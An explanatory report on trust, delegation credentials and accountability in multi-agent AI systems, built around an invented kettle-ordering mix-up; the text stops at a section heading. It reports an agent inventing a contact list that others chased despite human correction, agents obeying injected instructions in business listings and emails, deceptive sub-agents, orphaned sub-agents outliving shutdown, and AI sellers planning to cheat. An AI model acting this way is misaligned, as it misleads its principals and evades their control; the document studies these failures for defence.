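# Trust and accountability for multi-agent AI systems that act with little human input

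## What multi-agent AI systems are, and what trust and accountability mean

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another's knowledge or actions. Companies have begun to use these systems for writing software, handling customers' questions and running internal IT services, and in some of them nobody looks at the individual steps. These systems save labour only if people can rely on the agents without checking everything they do. Somebody also has to answer for the damage when that reliance is misplaced.

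### Agents and the links between them

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to do something like place an order. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, divide this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which it translates the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. It can also pause for a person's approval. The scaffold provides resources such as a memory, a search tool or access to stock records. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent, even if a language model does the work at every stage. When they write that an agent plans or negotiates, they mean that its outputs look like those of a person doing so,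 and they make no claim about whether it has understanding or intent.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which emphasises control over the work and leaves out the person served. Both elements matter for accountability. If an agent acts for nobody in particular, it is unclear who should answer for it, and if it chooses its own steps, it is hard to check in advance. Lassiter and Bent also point out that people use "agent" for a program that calls a tool, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and a program that changes its behaviour over time, though each needs different tests. A claim that "agents" have proved reliable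 may therefore be true of the first kind but not the other two.

Agents form a system when they are linked by any channel through which one affects another. The link may be a structured request between programs, a message in plain English, or a folder that several agents read from and write to. Shared folders are easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage runs with agents from several companies. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

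Most designs follow or mix a few patterns. Some coding products use an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to worker agents. These teams can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Customer service more often uses a chain of specialists, in which a routing agent sends a question to, say, the refunds agent and then drops out, so often only one agent is active at a time. Passing a task or result from one agent to another is called a handoff. The next agent has less to guess if a claims agent fills in fixed fields for the policy number, date and amount than if it writes a paragraph.

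Agents from different organisations can also interact without either being in charge. For example, a buyer's agent may bargain with a seller's agent when neither company can inspect the other's agent. Systems that companies deliberately connect were still rare in mid-2026, judging by Reid and colleagues' conversations with industry.

### How much a person still does

"Little human input" covers a wide range of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

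At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, but takes only the steps the operator has requested or approved. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and drafts and can pause it, but cannot take over the work. An approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, for instance when it needs a password. An observer can read the activity log during the work and receives a finished report, but can intervene only by switching the agent off.

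Scales like this are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC uses the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk and calls for stricter controls as the level rises.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended all day if it only does arithmetic. The weak agent then has a lot of autonomy but little of what they call agency, because its tools let it do almost nothing. An agent's level alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. The upper levels can also differ less in risk than they appear to. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent that needs only a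 simple approval before earning money is about as risky as one that can do so unaided.

In this scheme, the user is whoever issues the request, human or AI. When agents work for other agents, a purchasing agent that asks for approval before every order may therefore be asking an AI orchestrator. Each agent can have a modest level of autonomy while the system as a whole runs with no person involved. The amount of human input depends on where people are in the chain and whether they see every action, only the exceptional ones, or just the end result.

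### Who governs the agents

The reasons to trust an agent depend heavily on who can impose rules on it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and can inspect or stop any of them. Trust is based on provenance, meaning the organisation knows each agent directly. It need not have built the agents itself. If a vendor runs the model or the agent, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and customer as jointly deploying one agent.

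Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The organisations may negotiate these rules themselves, or a marketplace operator may set them. An agreement covers obligations and disputes, while shared infrastructure can handle identity, message formats and monitoring. Trust is mediated by the framework, which a buyer relies on when they cannot inspect the seller's agent. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework for both. Federated governance can also apply between departments of a single company if their interests diverge.

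Open settings have no common authority. An agent may meet a counterparty whose owner and aims are unknown, and which may not even be an agent. Distrust is the default until the agent can verify the counterparty, which might mean checking a cryptographic proof that a known company stands behind it. According to Reid and colleagues, standards for such proofs exist, but widely trusted public infrastructure for issuing and checking them does not. Past behaviour is a poor substitute for verification because a counterparty can deal honestly over small sums and then cheat on a large one.

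A company can use this scheme to see where its own power to fix things ends, but the scheme is less useful as a scale of danger. A company that knows an agent's provenance knows whose agent it is, but not whether the agent will get things right. The phantom contact list, for example, spread among agents that one operator ran. An agent in an open setting can also do little harm if the company that sends it there gives it few enough tools. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a setting by choosing to operate there, but one of their warnings suggests that this can also happen by accident. A service agent built for human customers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer has an AI assistant talk to it instead.

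### A running example and its parties

In an invented example, a retailer uses an orchestrator to keep its shops in stock. The orchestrator gets a forecast of kettle demand from a forecasting agent and passes it to a purchasing agent, which places an order with a supplier's sales agent. The two companies have a standing supply agreement, and each runs its own agents. No employee of either company sees the order before it goes through. The retailer needed 1,000 kettles, but a week later 10,000 arrive, with an invoice for all of them. The forecast may have been wrong, the orchestrator may have garbled a correct forecast, or the purchasing agent may have ordered 1,000 single kettles while the sales agent processed the order as 1,000 cartons of ten. Each company's logs cover only its own side. The retailer wants to return 9,000 kettles, but the supplier wants to be paid for the full order.

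The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people negotiate for the suppliers. The setting is singular inside the retailer and federated between the two companies.

Several parties have a stake in what went wrong. The developer built the model or the agents. The deployer put the agents into service, and here there are two, the retailer and the supplier. A user gives an agent a task, and a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Someone who consults a chatbot is often both, but here the orchestrator gives the forecasting agent its task, while the retailer is the principal. The difference matters because dismissal and fines do not deter software such as the orchestrator, so responsibility has to be traced to a person or an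 organisation.

That leaves the injured third party. Suppose an overstacked pallet of surplus kettles falls on a delivery driver who works for neither company. The driver agreed to nothing, chose none of the agents and cannot see anyone's logs.

### Trust, and answering for what happens

Trust is willingness to rely on an agent without checking everything it does. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify that reliance. If the forecasting agent does well for fifty quiet weeks and the retailer stops checking its numbers just before Christmas, the retailer trusts the agent more than it should, because those weeks never tested it on a surge in demand.

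Some evidence suggests that overall track records mislead in this way. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, into 30 types of task and found that the winning models differed substantially from type to type. The data record which single answers people preferred, so they are only weak evidence of how uneven agents are on long tasks. Gu also warns that showing users a high score can lead them to rely on a model too much.

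Too little trust also causes problems. Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, found that some users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go. A manager who re-checks every order from a dependable purchasing agent duplicates the agent's work.

Attribution is finding which agents, people and steps caused an outcome. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain the outcome and bear consequences for it. People often use the two terms interchangeably after a failure. Suppose the retailer's logs prove that the purchasing agent added the extra zero, but the agent ran under an account that several departments shared. The investigators know the cause but cannot name anyone who must answer for it. Reid and colleagues call this a principal attribution failure, and consider it a gap in controls that existing technology can close.

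Accountability can also exist without attribution. The retailer can make its head of purchasing answerable in advance for every automated order, so that she owes the board an explanation even if no investigator finds the faulty step. Reid and colleagues include assigning accountability in advance among their suggested controls. It is particularly useful when every agent acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions, so there is no faulty step to find.

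Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. On the usual view, people deserve blame only if they had some knowledge of what they were doing and some control over it. If the head of purchasing started yesterday, she is accountable for the kettles but does not deserve blame. An engineer who noticed months ago that the two companies counted in different units, and kept quiet to save himself work, deserves blame even if nobody ever asks him to account for it.

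Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it, and the law determines when it applies. The head of purchasing may lose her bonus over the kettles without owing anyone damages. In many countries a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, so it can be liable without being to blame. A warehouse clerk who guesses that the order is a mistake, but loads the lorry anyway to get home on time, may be to blame without being liable. Agents might also cause harms that someone seems to have a duty to answer for, even though nobody had the knowledge or control that blame requires. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

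## How agents prove who they act for and what they may do

Before the supplier ships any kettles, it needs to know that the purchasing agent acts for the retailer and that the retailer allowed it to place this order. Authentication confirms an identity, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. Websites have handled both for years. A traveller can let a calendar app read her flight bookings without giving it her airline password. The airline issues the app a token, a piece of data that lets it read the itinerary and do nothing else, even while she is offline. The usual protocol for this is OAuth 2.0. A later protocol, OpenID Connect, adds a provider such as Google that confirms who the user is. Many designs for agents build on these two protocols.

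### Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed using three tokens. The first is the user's ID token, which an ordinary login already produces. The second is an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address where others can check whether it has been cancelled. With these tokens, a service can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action.

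*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes recording an agent's type, model, version and provider, plus an identifier for the individual running copy. If the retailer runs 20 copies of its purchasing agent, only that last identifier shows which one bought the kettles. An agent can also change while keeping its name, for instance when a vendor replaces the underlying model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation.

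If the purchasing agent logged in with the head of purchasing's account, the supplier could not tell the agent's orders from hers, and the agent would gain all her other powers, such as signing contracts. Reid and colleagues advise against both borrowed and shared accounts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise argues in an August 2026 blog post that agents need their own identifiers and permissions, linked to the identity of whoever operates them.

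The grant of authority also has to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. If an agent is told to buy "sensible quantities of kitchenware", a language model has to interpret the instruction, and it may misread it or accept an attacker's reinterpretation. South and colleagues conclude that plain-language limits are too unreliable to use on their own. Formal rules, such as a list of permitted accounts, are exact, but they can become very long and they fit open-ended tasks badly. As a compromise, South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves before conventional software enforces them. The user can still miss a mistranslation, especially in a long set of rules.

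### Checking the credential

The agent presents its grant as a credential, a statement that carries the issuer's digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it, so the supplier's software can detect a forged spending limit without contacting the retailer. Some credentials work for whoever holds them, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists their theft and reuse among the main threats to multi-agent systems. One defence is to tie the credential to a key held by its sender, so that a thief would need that key too.

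The supplier's agent has to prove its identity too, since an impostor could otherwise take the retailer's order and money. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim. Unless each verifies the other, a third party can pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims.

A check can also come too early. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation that takes several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend checking at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff.

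### Authority that can only shrink

An agent that passes work to a sub-agent can pass on some or all of its authority, but never more than it has. Security researchers call this attenuation. In the formal version in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), each grant has a set of permitted actions, C, and a set of obligations and conditions, O, such as a duty to obtain a receipt. If the holder of grant 1 issues grant 2, the new grant is valid only if

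C₂ ⊆ C₁ and O₂ ⊇ O₁.

The sub-agent may therefore do only what its parent may do, under all of the parent's conditions and possibly more. The same limit applies in longer chains because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original, so the last agent can do nothing that the first grant ruled out. This holds only if a checkpoint outside the agents verifies every link in the chain.

Suppose kettles cost £20 each and the head of purchasing authorises the orchestrator to restock the shops. The orchestrator authorises the purchasing agent, which creates a sub-agent to fill in the supplier's order form.

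| | Orchestrator | Purchasing agent | Order-form sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | All small appliances | Kettles and toasters | One model of kettle |
| Limit per order | £50,000 | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Expires | Sunday, midnight | Friday, 6 pm | Friday, 3 pm |

The purchasing agent could not give its sub-agent a £30,000 limit, even though the orchestrator could spend that much. It also could not add blenders to the list or let the sub-agent work on Saturday. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a checkpoint can enforce these limits. The checkpoint starts with the last agent's credential and works back to the original grant. At every step, it checks that the signature is valid, that the authority narrowed, and that no one has revoked the grant. It does not rely on the result of an earlier check, and any failure invalidates the whole chain.

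These checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on cA2A, a system that adds them to messages between agents. Its developers tested it on 5,400 generated chains, and verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. The system also rejected credentials that were reused or spliced in from another chain. The results are good evidence that software can apply the rule with little delay, but we can't tell from generated chains whether companies will choose sensible limits.

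The rule's main advantage is that it does not depend on the sub-agent behaving well. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a sub-agent assigned only to analyse a document that tries to write to the user's mailbox. The checkpoint blocks the write because nobody passed on that permission, and it would do so even if an attacker fully controlled the sub-agent.

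### Which check would have stopped the kettles

Suppose the forecast is wrong, or the orchestrator garbles it, and the purchasing agent orders 10,000 kettles for £200,000. The checkpoint rejects the order because it is eight times the agent's spending limit. The product list would not have stopped the order, because kettles are on it, and the expiry time would not have stopped an order placed on Friday morning.

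The spending limit may also miss an error caused by the confusion over cartons. An order for 1,000 kettles comes to £20,000 and passes the retailer's checkpoint, but the supplier's system then treats it as 1,000 cartons of ten, which come to £200,000. To catch the mistake, the supplier would have to compare its own total with the limit in the retailer's credential before accepting the order. Reid and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either side commits. If the form has a field for the number of individual items, one agent enters 1,000 and the other 10,000, and software can spot the mismatch.

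A limit per order also does not prevent ten separate orders for 1,000 kettles. The shrinking rule applies to each grant on its own, so the orchestrator could give three purchasing agents £25,000 each, and together they could spend more than its own £50,000. A shared running total would prevent both problems. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each purchase against both a transaction limit and an aggregate limit, and reserving the money in a single indivisible step before the purchase goes ahead, so that two agents cannot both spend the last £25,000.

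### Taking authority back

Expiry is the simplest way to end a grant, because the credential contains its end date and nobody has to send a message. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a credential, but an agent that works for weeks needs constant renewals. Revocation ends a grant early, but it works only if notice reaches everyone who might accept the credential. A company can arrange this among its own systems. Reid and colleagues say that open settings have no reliable way to broadcast a revocation, and that existing decentralised systems fall back on short expiry times.

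Revocation is more complicated when several parties share an agent. If the grocery and appliance departments both use the forecasting agent and the grocery department withdraws, the appliance department should not be cut off. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links, so the shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid.

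A credential can also remain valid after it is no longer safe to accept. Suppose the retailer's security team discovers at noon that someone has tampered with the purchasing agent. The agent's credential runs until 6 pm, and every signature still verifies. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that systems need an explicit rule for whether such an event should immediately restrict the agents further down the chain, before anyone formally revokes a credential.

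### What is in use in late 2026

Consumer payments by agents have moved from specification to live use. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Holders of some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards can authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the transaction. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

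Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a published specification for showing what a buyer agreed to. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked payment mandate for the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. *Provable Authority* explains that a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the transaction, ties the authorisation to those contents. A mandate for a £20,000 order therefore could not support a £200,000 charge, although it would not recover goods that had already shipped.

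Version 0.2 of AP2 added "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent buys on instructions the user approved beforehand. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, which is still writing its own specifications. The group is starting from AP2 and also drawing on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user authorised.

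Standards for identity and delegation are more fragmented outside payments. *AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the main standards in April and rated only the related WIMSE and SPIFFE standards as available. These give programs a verifiable identity but do not cover what those programs may do. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, leaves identity out by design. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish a description of itself so that others can find it. A signature on the description reveals tampering, but A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. The supplier could use A2A to confirm that nobody had altered the purchasing agent's description, but would still need other proof that the retailer had authorised the order.

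The fuller schemes are mostly proposals. South and colleagues' delegation token and the agent-specific version of OpenID Connect are both proposals, although they build on widely used protocols. A broader design called AIMS is a draft by individual contributors at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and it has unresolved security questions. In its March 2026 response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a gap between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

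NIST is at an early stage with agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft concept for a project. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines could benefit agents that use such tokens, but they are not an identity system for agents. The US government lacks a unified one across its own agencies, an official told PYMNTS (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

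Many other bodies are working on related standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect. A retailer and a supplier that want the full chain of checks today would still have to agree on how to assemble it.

### The confused deputy

A program with valid credentials can still use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. In the classic case, a user asks a compiler, a program that translates code, to write its output over a file that the user has no right to change. The compiler has permission to change that file for its own record-keeping, so it overwrites the file.

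*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request, but not the read-only limit, to a finance sub-agent, which makes the payment with its own valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the sub-agent but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

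Language models are particularly prone to this. Reid and colleagues note that developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An attacker's request can also arrive in the same stream of text as the documents an agent has to read.

Agents should be able to do some things that the requester could not do personally. A shopper cannot move money between banks, for example, but may ask a payment company to do so. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. If the original request permits an agent only to convert a file, no agent later in the chain may overwrite that file for that request, whatever other powers the agent has. In the invoice case, carrying the read-only limit along the chain would have blocked the payment.

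The rule gives less protection when the user has permitted what the attacker wants. If a dishonest supplier's message persuades the purchasing agent to buy overpriced kettles within its £25,000 limit, the purchase falls inside every grant in the chain.

### Sub-agents without a mandate

Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. In a related failure, an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent that has it. The shrinking rule prevents this only if the new agent's authority has to come from its creator. The rule fails if, for example, the system gives every new purchasing agent a standard account with a £25,000 limit.

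To prevent orphans, Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down everything it launched. Time limits on sub-agents and caps on their number serve as a fallback if this fails. Expiring credentials are not enough, because an agent without a valid credential can still use up computing time and do anything that requires no permission. A company can impose these controls on its own machines, but in open settings nobody can shut down an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

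### Permission and good judgement

An order can pass all of these checks and still be a bad decision. If the retailer needs 1,000 kettles and the agent orders 1,200, the £24,000 order still passes. So does an order for 1,000 kettles in a colour that nobody buys. The supplier can confirm that the retailer's agent placed the order and had the authority to do so, but not that the forecast behind it made sense. Whether the order legally binds the retailer and whether the supplier should rely on the agent's reputation are separate questions.

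The limits also depend on someone's judgement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a language model may choose the scope of a grant, in which case cryptography only prevents later agents from widening it. A grant that is too broad can also make misuse harder to notice. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on 2026 guidance from government cyber agencies, describes compromised agents using excessive permissions to approve payments while appearing legitimate in the logs. The retailer could reduce the risk by lowering the purchasing agent's limit to £21,000, which would have stopped the order for 1,200 kettles. But the lower limit would also stop the agent from buying 1,200 when the shops need that many for Christmas, unless a person raises it.

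## How agents decide whether to rely on one another

Credentials don't show whether an order or a forecast is any good, so an agent needs other grounds for relying on the sender. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists six possible grounds for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Credentials supply proof, and spending limits are a constraint. An agent can also rely on what the sender says about itself, what others say about the sender, or what the sender's owner would lose by cheating. It can also check the message or the result, or ask several agents and see whether they agree.

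### Names and self-descriptions

A sender's description of itself is easy to read and almost as easy to fake. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. Some businesses added invented awards and reviews to their descriptions, or text disguised as system instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models sent extra payments to these businesses, and often sent them every payment when the descriptions contained fake instructions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

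Every model, though, tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Replying quickly helped a business more than anything else the researchers measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the fake awards barely influenced, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The customers and businesses were synthetic and the models date from 2025, so newer agents may compare more offers before choosing.

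Names can mislead inside a single company too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an orchestrator relies on the brand displayed beside a sub-agent, such as its model family. Each of the 1,890 tasks gave an orchestrator four sub-agents. Three worked for the user, while the fourth had private instructions that led it to ignore or further some danger, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes every cache folder. The researchers could change the labels without telling the orchestrator. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and harness.

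The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful, and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them to present outsiders as the orchestrator's relatives and relatives as outsiders. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on what the system finally did. The risky answer determined the system's final action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. Some comparisons also changed the models behind the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

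When another sub-agent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer 72% of the time, averaged over the 16 systems. This figure excludes the many runs in which no sub-agent objected. In the eight systems that Mao and colleagues examined most closely, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer, even when the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents.

In tests with one orchestrator model, adding proof that the labels were genuine worsened the score for harm at the end of the task under all three harnesses. The researchers attribute this to proof making a label more credible without improving the answer behind it. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score got slightly worse under two of the three harnesses. Hiding them also raised the time per task from 153 to 270 seconds under one harness.

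### Reputation

A buyer's agent that has never dealt with a supplier can look at what others have reported. ERC-8004, a public standard for agents on Ethereum and other blockchains, lets anyone register an agent and anyone except its owner or operators rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that also found many registrations and little activity.

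Between 59% and 91% of reviewers who rated agents showed signs of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many different reviewers. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

The usual summary of a set of ratings is their average, which is easy to move. If n ratings average m, one new rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

brings the average to any target t. ERC-8004 puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have taken it to zero. A cap of 100 helps only a little. A supplier with ten ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 by adding ten fake ratings of 100, and the median agent needed just one. Each rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The standard itself warns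 against unfiltered averages and leaves it to others to screen the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such screening system existed yet.

Payments are better evidence than opinions because they cost money, but a fraudster can still pay himself. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only payments that connect a seller to businesses the buyer already trusts. A thousand fake accounts that pay one another gain nothing unless money also reaches them from that trusted network. The researchers, who work at the payments company Circle, tested the idea on 66 million agent payments and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost a fifth of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard recommendation method. But the 66 million payments were worth only $6.1 million, or about nine cents each, and a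 fifth of such spending would be little to pay for a fraud worth £200,000.

In *AgentValve* (2026), each agent states how much it trusts others, and the trust links between buyer and seller cap what the buyer will pay, however good the seller's reputation looks. *ERC-8107*, a proposal for Ethereum, would let agents vouch for agents they know. All of these schemes put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no more links to the buyer than a fraudster does.

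A general score also has to cover very different kinds of work. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft and not an adopted standard, would combine an agent's origin, past behaviour and standing with its peers into a number between 0 and 1. Gu found that the best model varies with the type of task, which suggests that this number could mislead. For example, a sales agent with an excellent record of prompt delivery may still confuse kettles with cartons.

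### Deposits

A bad rating deters cheating only if the agent's owner can't easily start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. In simplified form, cheating pays if

G > (V − V₀) + K + D.

G is the immediate gain and V is the future income the current reputation would bring. V₀ is the future income after starting again, K is the cost of getting back into business, and D is any deposit the owner forfeits.

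Suppose a supplier could keep a £40,000 prepayment without shipping any kettles. It would lose a reputation worth £50,000 in future profit, but it could spend £5,000 to re-establish itself under a new identity worth £20,000. Cheating would therefore cost it £35,000 and bring in £40,000, a net gain of £5,000. A £10,000 deposit, forfeited if it cheated, would make cheating unprofitable. A better reputation alone might not, because buyers also entrust larger sums to sellers with better records, which raises the gain from cheating along with the value of the reputation.

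Deposits make honest business more expensive because every seller has to tie up money. In the model, they can also change how much effort a seller puts into quality. Someone also has to decide when a seller forfeits the deposit. Gatta and colleagues describe a related proposal, ERC-8183, in which an evaluator either releases a held payment to the seller or refunds the buyer. Both sides then have to rely on the evaluator to distinguish fraud from an honest dispute over the goods.

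Agents built on language models can work out when cheating would benefit them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that in simulated markets where only reputation restrained the sellers, every AI seller planned to exploit the approaching end of trading, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. Nobody had instructed them to. The experiment measured the sellers' plans, which are weaker evidence than actual cheating.

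### How errors build up along a chain

Inside the retailer, ordinary mistakes matter more than fraud. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and any single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a check after every step catches 80% of errors and the agents correct those, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

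This assumes that the checker never damages good work. If it also spoils 1% of the correct steps, each step succeeds 98.05% of the time and the whole job only 67% of the time. That error rate eliminates a third of the checker's benefit.

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured how often agents in a chain correct errors in each other's work or introduce new ones. For each multiple-choice question, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gave the final answer. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general reasoning.

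As planner, Gemini gave a wrong first answer to 7% of the general reasoning questions, and GPT-4o to 40%. Executors and critics corrected a wrong answer in 1.3% to 10% of cases, depending on the model and role, and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9%. The percentages for executors and critics seem to be shares of all questions, not of the errors they could have corrected, so they can't replace the 80% in the calculation above.

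Barrak concludes that the vast majority of lasting failures begin with a flawed plan. The evidence does not fully support this, because Barrak reports how often planners were wrong but not what share of the failures started with them. The scoring rule also counts a failure as the planner's whenever all three agents get a question wrong. Some of those questions may have been so hard that the executor would have failed even without a flawed plan.

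Barrak also compared loose handoffs with structured ones, in which each agent's output has to pass validation and follow a consistent format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% with loose handoffs to 98% with structured ones. But in the structured chains, Claude as planner already had 96% of those questions right before handing anything over, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the handoff, such as how Barrak prompted the first agent. On the logic questions, no combination gained more than four percentage points, and two got very slightly worse.

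The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and were roughly eight to ten times slower. The best chain barely beat Gemini working alone, which suggests that a chain adds little on questions one model can answer by itself. However, the questions were short, and a job that spans two companies requires handoffs anyway.

For the kettles, the main benefit of a structured message is that ordinary software can check it, as it could check the acknowledgement of terms that Reid and colleagues suggest. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier work on the limits of putting a language model in sole charge of security procedures, which is a reason to keep such checks outside the model. The software still can't detect a wrong forecast if the number is in the right field.

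### Agreement among several agents

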